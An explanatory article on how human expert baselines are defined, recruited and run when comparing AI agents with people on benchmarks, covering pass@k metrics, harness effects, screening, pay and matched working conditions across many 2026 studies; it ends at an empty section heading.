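# Human expert baselines in the evaluation of AI agents

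## What a human expert baseline is

A human expert baseline is the measured performance of skilled people on the tasks given to an AI agent. Researchers use it to interpret the agent's score.

An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using tools and acting on an environment, such as a file system, a website or a simulated cockpit. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that the abilities that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate. An agent may change dozens of things before it stops, whereas a chatbot gives an answer that an examiner can mark against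 a key.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 73 emergencies, including engine failures, fires and dead alternators, in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its attempts, and the weakest in 12.3%. The results table includes no pilots, so readers can't tell from it whether 72.6% is a good score. A licensed pilot at the same simulated controls might have scored 60% or 99%, and each would lead to a quite different conclusion about the model.

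### Runs, pass rates and harnesses

A run is one attempt at one task. Agents often succeed on a task in one run and fail it in the next, so researchers usually repeat each task and then have to choose how to count. Three counts are common:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed.
- pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed.

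Here is an invented example, with four tasks and three runs of each.

| Task (invented) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success |
| B | success | failure | success |
| C | failure | success | failure |
| D | failure | failure | failure |

Six of the twelve runs succeed, so pass@1 is 50%. The agent completes three of the four tasks at least once, so pass@3 is 75%. It completes only task A every time, so pass^3 is 25%. Suppose a professional tries each task once and completes three, or 75%. The like-for-like comparison is with the agent's pass@1 of 50%. The agent's pass@3 equals the professional's score, but the agent had three tries at each task and the professional had one.

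If every run succeeded independently with the same probability p, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k would equal p^k. Real agents depart from this because their success rates vary by task. For GPT-5.6-sol in the cockpit, p = 0.726 would imply a pass^3 of about 38%, but Yuan and colleagues measured 53.4%. The model succeeded in 97% of runs on in-flight engine shutdowns in the twin-engined Piper, but in only 8% of runs on engine fires in the same aircraft. An average over tasks hides this variation in both human and agent results.

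The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions, and it can change the score considerably. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build working AI agents for simulated business customers. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, and 45% in the researchers' harness when both included instructions to test and improve the work before submitting it. Without those instructions, it scored higher in the researchers' harness (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%). Some of this difference is noise, since each figure is based on three builds per task, and the two harnesses had different budgets. Still, a report that a model beat or lost to human experts describes how the model performed in a particular harness.

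### What a human figure adds

At the most basic level, a human attempt can show whether a task is possible and whether the scoring recognises success. Benchmarks fail these checks surprisingly often. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of the 46 web-browser problems in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, had broken because the live websites had changed since its release. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Having a competent person attempt those tasks would have exposed the fault quickly, because correct work would have been marked as failing.

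Scores can also be too high, and a human baseline helps less with that error. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, ahead of one built on GPT-4o. So a score needs a low reference point as well as a human one. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing machine-learning experiments, gives every task both a deliberately weak submission and an expert baseline.

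Difficulty is where human figures change the reading of a score most. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of their seven tasks. On the banking task the agent averaged 0.09 out of 1, which looks dismal until one sees that the two people scored 0.09 and 0.21. On the invoice-checking task the agent averaged a respectable 0.72, and both people scored 0.99. The agent's better result is the one that falls further short of human work. (Two people per task is a very small sample, and the agent's averages cover successful builds only, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.)

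Employers want to know whether an agent could replace a professional. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a collection of more than 1,000 tasks from 55 fields of work, claims that passing shows an agent is ready for sustained, economically valuable work in the profession. Its graders check the agent's output against references and marking criteria that experts supplied. These materials describe what good work contains, but not how often working professionals would meet the standard given the same files and the same time. Without that figure, any pass mark is hard to interpret.

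A model that ties with professionals on a benchmark has matched them only on the parts of the job that the benchmark tests. In the cockpit study, the models read instruments and set switches while a hypothetical captain flies the aircraft. Yuan and colleagues state that their results do not establish that any model is safe for real aviation.

### Five meanings of "human baseline"

Researchers use "human baseline" to mean at least five different things, so readers should check which meaning applies in a given paper.

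In the strict sense defined above, a baseline consists of measured attempts by people who did not write the tasks. Researchers score these attempts as they score the agent's. *TasteVal* recruited 24 such baseliners, at least two per task, and gave them the same limits on computing and time as the agents. Only attempts of this kind produce a human score on the agent's scale, so only they can show whether the agent did better or worse than these people on these tasks. The comparison also depends on people's working conditions. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use Claude Code with an earlier Claude model, so their scores measure the performance of people working with an AI assistant.

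A baseline can also be a professional's finished deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck, that an expert produced once and that judges compare with the agent's version. GDPval is the best-known case. It covers 44 occupations and, as *ShellBench* (2026) describes it, relies on experts who compare the two pieces without knowing which is which. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on harnesses that improve themselves, reuses GDPval's professional deliverables with three language models as the judges. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, the majority decides, and the result is a win rate. A win rate above 50% means that the judges preferred the agent's piece more often than the professional's. It does not show whether either piece was good enough to use, or how often a second professional would have beaten the first.

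Experts' estimates take even less work to collect, because an expert can judge how hard a task is or how long it would take without anyone completing it. Estimates of working time can be used to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. But estimates are an unreliable guide to success. The participants in Srivastava and colleagues' study rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 after attempting it, so they were better informed than most estimators. They rated a task on customer calls 2.5 and one on customer records 4, yet the average human score was 0.60 on both. Such ratings can help a benchmark's builders sort tasks into easy and hard, but they cannot replace a success rate.

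Competitions provide results from many people at once. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, compares agents with people who entered contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. This shows roughly where an agent would have finished among the entrants. But entrants choose to take part, and some work for weeks while others submit only once, so beating half of them is not equivalent to beating half of the working professionals in the field.

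Finally, a benchmark's developers can write a solution themselves, which Zhu and colleagues recommend doing in the form of an automatic "oracle" solver. Every task in the cockpit benchmark had to pass two checks to be included: a solver that did nothing had to score zero, and a reference solver had to reach every goal without a safety violation. The second check proves that a safe solution exists, so the nine of twelve models that never succeeded on the electrical-fire tasks did not fail because the tasks were impossible. It doesn't show how well people would do. The reference solver scores 100% by design because its developers knew the answers, while the models had to recall the emergency procedures from memory. A pilot under the same rule might also have missed steps.

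### Why baselines are rare

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents for computer security, published between January 2023 and March 2026. Twelve compared the agent with people, 36 with conventional security tools, and 28 with other agents. The survey covers only computer security, which has plenty of professionals to recruit, so the 12% may not hold in other fields. Srivastava and colleagues call non-AI baselines rare in agent benchmarks generally, but they cite Zhu and colleagues, whose own assessments are mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that results from human experts were reported for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, but that no non-AI baseline was reported for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

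The time required explains a good part of this. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets with a team of four finance experts, took about 2,095 person-hours to develop, roughly a full-time working year for one person. All of that time went into the tasks, the marking criteria and the automated judge, and a human baseline would have taken more. *TasteVal* paid each baseliner for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the task began, so preparation alone took between 96 and 384 hours for 24 people.

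Repeated runs make the problem worse. Yuan and colleagues collected three runs per task from each of their twelve models, 2,628 in total. A person who has solved a task remembers what worked, so each further independent attempt needs another qualified person. Human baselines therefore seldom include a measure like pass^k.

Nie and colleagues give a different reason, a problem that money would not entirely solve. They argue that human comparisons are hard to standardise because expertise varies and because people's solutions often rely on tacit strategies that a benchmark does not record. Two laboratories could each hire "experienced penetration testers" (people paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) and get quite different baselines for the same tasks. Comparisons with a software tool avoid this problem because anyone can run the same version again.

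### Completing a task and completing it safely

A safe completion is a run that meets every goal of the task without breaking any safety constraint. An unsafe completion also meets every goal but breaks at least one constraint.

A run can reach its goal and still violate a safety constraint, because goals usually describe the final state, while safety constraints cover everything that happens before it. The handbook for the Cessna 172S, one of the two aircraft in the cockpit study, includes a warning to make sure that a cabin fire is out before letting in outside air to clear the smoke. A crew might open the vents while the fire is still burning, shut them again, put the fire out and then complete the rest of the checklist. Every switch would end up in the correct position, but the crew would still have fed air to a fire. Yuan and colleagues score such a run as a failure, since a later recovery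 does not erase an earlier violation.

Human experts also take shortcuts, so a baseline that records only whether they finished doesn't show whether they finished safely. To compare agents and experts on safe completion, researchers need to record both groups' actions along the way and score them against the same constraints. Few existing benchmarks are set up for this. *ShellBench* lists seven benchmarks of professional work, one of which has a safety component. In the security survey, 70 of the 100 papers report no measure of safety or reliability, and only twelve include people, so at most twelve can have compared an agent's safety record with a human one.

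## Who is recruited and what counts as expertise

The people whose attempts make up a baseline are its reference group. A claim that an agent performs "below expert level" is only as reliable as the choice of this group. Researchers have to decide whom the group should represent, check recruits' skills, give them suitable tasks, pay them, and keep them separate from the task writers. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the human score.

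### Defining the population

The population is the group that the baseliners should represent, such as corporate lawyers or adults in general. Researchers almost never have a full list of this group to sample from at random, so they recruit people they can reach, who may differ from the rest of the population.

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) set agents 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The 256 experts who built and checked the tasks came from a marketplace for professional talent run by Mercor, the company behind the benchmark. They had a mean of 12.9 years' experience (median 11.0) and included former McKinsey and BCG consultants, bankers from Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, and lawyers at Disney and other Fortune 500 companies.

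This is a senior group with prestigious employers. In banking, "analyst" usually means someone in the first few years of a career, so many of the people who wrote the analysts' tasks had probably left that rank long before. However, the averages cover all three professions, and the bankers may have been less experienced than the lawyers. Professionals who never joined the marketplace could not be selected, and they might have written different tasks.

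An expert pool can also consist of whoever volunteers. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) tested language models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport operations and aviation rules. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%, compared with an "informal expert reference" of about 95%. That reference comes from a small number of visitors who chose to take a quiz at an exhibition stand at Airspace World 2025, an industry conference. They answered a subset of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. People who doubted their knowledge could skip the quiz, so the volunteers may well have known more than the average attendee.

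The choice of questions could matter even more. The models that Brooker and Hughes analysed failed an average of 22.7% of the questions on airport ground operations and 53.0% of those on US regulations. If people find the same topics hard, a quiz weighted towards ground operations could produce a score up to 30 points higher than one on US regulations. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the conference visitors is only about 12 points. Brooker and Hughes describe the visitors' score as indicative, not a validated baseline. They still conclude that models remain substantially below expert reliability, but the quiz is too weak to support that conclusion.

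Convenience samples are still useful when researchers limit their claims to what the sample can support. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which studies how agents behave in games that mix cooperation with competition, uses 50 workers from Alibaba's crowdsourcing platform as a human reference. The paper calls them a convenience sample and does not present their choices as an estimate of how people generally behave.

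### Screening for skill

People who apply online can claim any job or qualification, so researchers test them before enrolling them. Some of these tests measure attention and others measure ability, a difference readers can easily miss in a methods section.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew 424 participants from a pre-qualified pool of people with experience testing AI models on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. The researchers used simple factual questions and instructions as attention checks and excluded four people who failed them. These checks did not measure whether the remaining 420 were good at the study's harder questions.

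A stricter screen can select a group that is more skilled than the profession it is meant to represent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on how much AI models help consultants, data analysts and managers. Its screening survey combined attention checks with tests of competence and removed about 90% of applicants. Rejecting mostly people who weren't really professionals would make the group more like the profession, but rejecting many working professionals who did badly on the test would make it more skilled than the profession. The rejection rate alone doesn't show which happened.

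Screening people on the benchmark's own type of task almost guarantees that the human baseline will be biased upward. For *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, five annotators from a professional annotation company watched training videos, worked through 300 practice examples and passed a qualification round. They then averaged 94.23% on the reasoning tasks, compared with 76.33% for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model. The human average describes people with a lot of practice at these puzzles, and it would exclude anyone who failed the qualification round. Someone seeing the puzzles for the first time might do much worse.

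### Matching people to tasks

A chemist is not an expert on every question in chemistry. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) took care over this in *SciPredict*, which asked models and scientists to predict the results of recently published experiments, using 405 questions from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The scientists were a separate group from the question writers and were more highly qualified. Of the scientists, 74.4% had doctorates, compared with 54.5% of the question writers, while 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. Their main field was biology for 48.7%, chemistry for 33.3% and physics for 17.9%. One third came from the United States, and the next largest groups were from Argentina and the United Kingdom.

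These percentages all fit a group of 39 people, or a multiple of 39. If there were 39, seven physicists would have covered roughly 100 physics questions in nine subfields, from plasma physics to optics, so it would have been hard to match questions closely to each physicist's specialty.

Sehwag and colleagues state that the scientists answered questions within their area of active research. This is hard to reconcile with their own list of the specialties of the scientists who covered each subject, which includes zoology under quantum physics, optics and high-energy physics, educational technology under organic chemistry, and oceanography under pharmacology. The list does not prove that anyone lacked the relevant expertise, since a zoologist may have a second specialty that isn't listed.

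Poor matching lowers the human score and makes the models look better by comparison. The scientists were right about 20% of the time and the models between 14% and 26%, so the best model led by only about six points. A few badly matched people could account for some of that lead, but they probably don't explain the low human score as a whole. The scientists did best in physics (26.0%), where the zoology label appears most often, and worst in chemistry (8.8%), which was also the hardest field for the models on average.

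An expert can also be matched too closely to a task. A program's longtime maintainer and a contractor opening it for the first time are both professional programmers, but the maintainer knows things about the program that an agent has no chance to learn.

### Paying people

Pay affects who accepts the work and how they do it. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents obey the law when they collect data from websites, used 180 people on Prolific as its human baseline and paid each a flat $9. They took between 20 and 40 minutes, so their hourly pay ranged from $27 for the fastest to $13.50 for the slowest. If checking a website's rules takes extra time, the flat fee penalises the careful behaviour that the baseline is meant to capture.

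Hourly pay removes that pressure, and *M3-BENCH* and the complementarity study both used it. But it gives people no reason to work quickly, which matters if the researchers are also timing the task.

Researchers can instead pay only for good work. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities that takes people up to five hours, offered $70 to participants whose submissions passed its quality screens. This discourages careless answers, but the final groups contain only people who passed, so the researchers have to define "careless" in a way that doesn't simply exclude low scorers.

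Participants drop out of long tasks. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers had up to three months to carry out a research idea that had come from either a person or a language model. They received $20 an hour, a $600 bonus for finishing, and the right to develop the project into a paper of their own. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished. Only one of the other 23 left because the idea was unworkable, and the rest gave personal reasons. The ideas therefore seem to have caused little of the dropout, but people with demanding jobs or families may have been the most likely to leave.

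The rate of $20 an hour is also low for skilled work. The consultants, analysts and managers in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* earned a base fee of $15 for a task of about 26 minutes, or roughly $35 an hour before incentives. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time building their questions, or about $46 an hour. With pay as low as $20, the chance of a publication was probably a large part of the attraction, and it appeals most to people early in a research career.

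### Keeping people independent of the task authors

Someone who wrote a task knows what the answer should look like and reads ambiguous instructions as intended. If the same person then provides the baseline, the human score will tend to be too high and faults in the task will stay hidden.

Even in recent work, the people who supply the human results sometimes also helped create the benchmark. The human score in *SocialReasonBench* (2026), a test of social reasoning about videos, comes from five members of the author team, who answered 107 questions each. In *CutVerse* (2026), ten professional creators wrote all 186 media-editing tasks and also recorded the reference solutions, so the recordings are not an independent baseline. *VGenST-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about space and time in video, avoids the problem by dividing its 25 annotators into three separate groups, so the ten people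 who provided the human baseline had no part in checking the questions.

Vidgen and colleagues had experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks carry out 96 of the 480 from scratch, to check whether people could complete them, whether the marking criteria were fair, and whether the time estimates were accurate. They found a minor problem in the instructions, criteria or metadata of 10% of these tasks, even though all of them had already been through several rounds of review. If the 96 were a random sample, the rate across the benchmark was probably between 5% and 18%, or roughly 25 to 85 tasks. The team corrected the problems and applied the same corrections to the rest of the dataset.

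The exercise also showed that the authors had overestimated how long the tasks would take, but the size of the error in the paper appears to be wrong. Vidgen and colleagues give it as 0.45 hours, or 33%. That is the difference between 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks, and 1.37 hours, the average time that the experts actually took on the 96. The average estimate for those same 96 tasks was 1.70 hours. The like-for-like calculation is:

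- 1.70 − 1.37 = 0.33 hours
- 0.33 ÷ 1.37 = 24%

The experts' estimates were therefore too high by about a quarter, not a third.

Vidgen and colleagues call this a baselining study but do not report how many of the 96 attempts met all the marking criteria, so there is no human score to compare with the agents' scores. The best agent scores were 24.0% for pass@1 (Gemini 3 Flash), 40.0% for pass@8 (GPT-5.2) and 13.4% for pass^8 (Gemini 3 Flash). Experts would not necessarily score 100%, because an attempt must meet every criterion and tasks have about four on average. An expert who met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 81% of four-criterion tasks.

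It also matters whether the experts wrote the tasks independently of the agents. While writing tasks, they could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. This tends to keep tasks that agents fail, and there was no similar filter for tasks that people fail, so any later comparison with people would put the agents at a disadvantage. There is weak evidence of this effect in the results. The three models the experts used for testing all scored about 18%, while the two top scorers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not used. The evidence is weak because GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Grok 4, which was not used either, scored lower at 15.2%.

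### Whether years of experience show expertise

Papers often cite years of experience as evidence of expertise, probably because the number is easy to collect. But it doesn't show how well someone works or whether their job included the kind of problem in the benchmark.

Long experience in aviation may be a poor guide to how well someone knows another country's rules. *Pre-Flight* provides some evidence of this. Brooker and Hughes, who each have around 25 years' experience in aviation, checked part of the question set against the source documents. They later saw that nearly all the models disagreed with the answer key on certain questions, looked again, and found two errors in the key. A few more answers are still in doubt. The errors were concentrated in US regulations, while Brooker and Hughes are based in London and in Christchurch, New Zealand. The evidence is inconclusive, because they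 may never have looked at the faulty questions in their first check.

Experts averaging more than a decade of experience wrote and reviewed the tasks in *APEX-Agents*, but they missed problems in about one in ten. The experts who found these problems had to do the tasks, whereas reviewers could approve a task after reading it.

Degrees have the same limitation as years of experience. Three quarters of the *SciPredict* scientists had doctorates, yet they were no more accurate than a middling model. However, they were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. For each question, they rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% on questions they rated 5. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore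 act on the scientists' most confident predictions and run experiments for the rest, but it could not safely use the models' predictions this way.

None of these three studies reports scores by years of experience, which would be the direct test. *AwarenessBench* gave the same questions to 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. A benchmark of legal work, for example, could adapt this design to compare trainees, mid-career lawyers and partners. If the partners did no better than the trainees, their seniority would be a poor reason to call the baseline "expert", at least for those tasks.

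### Laypeople and specialists

Some benchmarks deliberately use people without expertise. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) presents GauntletBench, which has 100 tasks in five professional applications, including a video editor, a 3D modeller and a circuit designer. Non-expert annotators succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks, while the best agent tested succeeded on 19.1%.

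The annotators had no professional training, so a lack of it cannot explain the agent's failures. The tasks require following events over time, reading graphics and reasoning in three dimensions, and the result is good evidence that the agent was much worse than ordinary people at using these abilities. It is weaker evidence of how the agent compares with a professional video editor, who would presumably also score above 80%.

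When an agent scores below specialists, the gap alone doesn't show whether it lacks specialist knowledge or a more ordinary ability. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 20 video professionals, with an average of six years' experience, write 100 production tasks and their marking criteria. The best agent scored just over 30%, far below human experts. It may have lacked the professionals' craft knowledge, or it may have failed to see what any layperson could see in the video. Testing laypeople on the same tasks would separate these explanations. If they also scored around 30%, the agent probably lacked professional knowledge.

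The inferences also run in different directions depending on whether the agent wins or loses.

| Result | Against laypeople | Against specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scores lower | It would probably lose to specialists too | It might still beat most people |
| Agent scores higher | It might still fall far short of specialists | It would probably beat laypeople too |

The table assumes that specialists do at least as well as laypeople. This is a safe assumption for contract law, but less so for tests of perception. *VGenST-Bench* chose baseliners from outside computer science to measure general reasoning about video. *SYNCR* (2026), which tests reasoning across several videos at once, used four graduate students with experience in machine learning or computer vision. Familiarity with such tests may or may not have helped them. Giving the same questions to people with and without this experience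 would show whether it makes a difference.

Whether an agent outperforms human specialists can depend on which specialists are recruited. Suppose that members of a profession pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks on average, that the best tenth of them average 90%, and that an agent passes 75%. Researchers who recruit at random from the profession will find the agent 15 points ahead, while those who recruit only from the best tenth will find it 15 points behind. Both results are correct, but an employer with routine work to assign needs the first comparison, and a client who can afford the best people in the field needs the second.

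The effect of relying on volunteers is harder to predict. Confident people may be more willing to volunteer, which would raise the score, as may have happened at the aviation conference. Volunteers may also tire of the work. The four *SYNCR* students, for example, answered 800 questions each. Researchers can make the likely bias easier to judge by reporting how many people they approached and how many of them agreed, failed the screening or dropped out.

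## Giving people and agents comparable conditions

Well-chosen experts can still produce a misleading baseline if they work under easier or harder conditions than the agent. Seven conditions matter in most comparisons: instructions, background knowledge, tools and interface, time, computing power, feedback, and number of tries.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how many decisions go into giving people and agents comparable conditions. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. To set a human baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, usually about ten per game. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed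 it. For each level that an agent completes, the foundation divides the baseline by the agent's number of moves and squares the result, so an agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%.

### Where conditions can differ

Fuller instructions help whichever side receives them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models got the same prompt and the same list of available moves, and that neither was told this was an ARC test. The models' prompt contains little more than a statement that they are playing a game and should try to win. Pay can also direct people's effort, as instructions do. Testers received $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, which rewarded them for finishing games but not for using fewer moves.

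Practice on similar tasks can give either people or agents an advantage, so ARC-AGI-3 counts only a person's first attempt at a game. ARC Prize did not use earlier results from people who played online previews for scoring, because some might have practised anonymously before logging in. A model's practice happens in training and is harder to detect. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning matched colours to the numbers ARC puzzles use for them, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the numbering. The model had therefore probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. ARC Prize now keeps 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games private. Benchmarks of professional work can't equalise prior knowledge in this way, because that knowledge is part of what they are meant to compare.

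An interface designed for one side puts the other at a disadvantage. People see the ARC-AGI-3 games as pictures, while models read each frame as text. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that the text format is not the factor limiting models' performance. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when it used a Duke University harness that let it run code to search its past moves. This result shows that a model can read the text well enough to win a game, but the format might still make games harder.

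Extra tools usually favour the agent. The human testers for ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad or code interpreter, whereas ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which OpenAI's flagship model could write and run programs in a research harness called PRO-LONG. In one game, the model built a maze solver and then a program to model patrol movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

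Time limits tend to favour agents because they work faster. Testers had 90 minutes per session, with a reminder to finish after 20 minutes on a game and a cutoff at 30. Most people who failed gave up well before either point, with the median unsuccessful attempt lasting 5.9 minutes. The limits may have affected how people played more than whether they finished. A model could think for as long as it liked before each move without lowering its score, whereas a person with a $5 bonus waiting in the next game had a reason to act quickly and learn by trial and error. Trial and error uses up moves, which makes the human baseline easier to beat.

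A limit on moves, by contrast, puts agents at a disadvantage. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that reaches five times the baseline number of moves on a level. People had no such limit. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow agent would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. But players must complete levels in order, and later levels count for more. An agent that took six times the baseline on the first of five levels and then matched people on the other four would score about 94% without the limit. If the limit ended its game, it would score zero. This is an extreme case, but ARC Prize later observed that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

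On tasks such as training a model, extra computing power gives a person or an agent an advantage because it allows more experiments. Researchers can give both the same hardware. However, an agent also uses computing power for its own reasoning, and researchers can't adjust a person's reasoning in the same way.

Feedback and repeated attempts give an advantage to the side that gets them, especially when it gets both. A programmer who can run a program, see it fail and fix it has a much easier task than a model that must get it right without running it.

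### Two defensible rules

Researchers can impose identical conditions on both sides, or they can let each side work as it normally would.

Testing people and models under identical conditions shows what each can do with the same information and resources. The main argument for doing so is that, when conditions differ, nobody can tell how much of a gap in scores comes from ability. Identical conditions also guard against human help hidden in the agent's set-up. ARC-AGI-3's human testers had no preparation, so the foundation behind the benchmark wants models to be tested without any either. With the Duke harness, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, so the high score partly reflected the skill of the people who designed the harness.

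Testing people and agents under their normal working conditions measures the results that someone could expect from hiring the person or using the agent. The strongest reason to do this is that identical conditions may be abnormal for one side or both. Comparing a programmer who has no debugger with a model that forgets its plans after every step, for example, is of little use to employers, who never have to choose between the two. However, normal practice varies between workplaces and changes over time. Many professionals now use AI themselves, for example.

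Either rule can produce a fair comparison, provided that researchers apply it to both sides.

### A close attempt at identical conditions

*TasteVal* takes unusual care to match conditions for people and models. Its eight machine-learning tasks are meant to measure skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results, separately from skill at programming. The person or model under test therefore only describes experiments in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It isn't told whether a person or a model sent the request. Another model checks each request and rejects any that are too vague or that dictate the details of the code.

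Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor for AI work, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The 24 human experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were each paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading, during which they wrote a short literature review, given only a rough summary of the problem. The models had no separate reading period, but their training data included a great deal of published research and they could search the web. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Their best attempt at each task became the baseline.

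The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needs 40 processor hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A second measure compares final scores, with 0 for a deliberately weak submission and 1 for the best expert. The researchers tested 20 models, with six runs per task. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
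|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose intervals lie entirely above 1. It needed less than half the experts' processor time to reach the same scores, but its final scores were only about 14% higher. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed their results.

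The same rules affected people and models differently. The monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' requests per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts had left out details. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten processor hours than in the first ten, which suggests that they were still learning an unfamiliar way of working. Rejected requests took the experts effort but used no processor time, which was their main budget.

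The experts also seem to have missed being able to see the code. All 24 used an assistant that answered questions about the coding agent's progress, asking a median of 28 questions each. Models used it in only 69% of runs, with a median of four questions in those runs. To check whether the division of labour held models back, the researchers let Opus 4.8 do its own coding. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the normal set-up, a difference well within the noise. They did not run this check on people, who might have done better if they had written their own code.

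Equal processor time also leaves the model's reasoning unlimited. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum, so this setting alone determines whether it appears behind or ahead of the experts. Giving both sides the same budget would help the models much more. An expert run cost an average of $9,123, including salary, and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so the money for one expert run would pay for about 32 model runs.

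In a further experiment on four of the tasks, the researchers tested the value of feedback by hiding the scoring method and the scores that models normally see as they work. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions, so the 0.54 reflects a comparison between a model without feedback and experts who had it. It probably understates how well the model would do against experts who also had no feedback.

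### When only the tools match

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) gave people and models the same tools but very different opportunities to use them. Twelve models wrote programs to control simulated robots in seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote the human solutions using the same commands for perception and movement.

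Fu and colleagues wrote the human programs themselves and could run each one, study what went wrong, fix it and try again. This took them less than a day for stacking cubes and two to three weeks for each of the harder tasks, such as inserting a peg. Their finished programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. In the main comparison, each model had to write a complete program without running it first, and no model matched the human programs. Gemini 3 Pro spent about 24 seconds writing a cube-stacking program from basic commands. Fu and colleagues report a significant gap between models and human experts, but much of it may be due to comparing untested code with tested code.

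The advantage shifts with CaP-Agent0, the paper's own agent. It can see what its program has done and write more code during the run, so it has a chance to recover if the robot drops a cube. The human-written programs are fixed before the run begins and can make only the corrections their writers planned for. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on several tasks.

Fu and colleagues describe 88.5% as close to the best that an engineer's fixed program can achieve, and say they mean to compare such programs with an agent that can correct itself. That comparison is useful to someone deciding how to run a robot, but it doesn't show whether people or models are better at programming one. To find that out, researchers could ask engineers to write a program without running it, or give the agent days of practice in the simulator and then test its final program without further changes.

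### The harness as a condition

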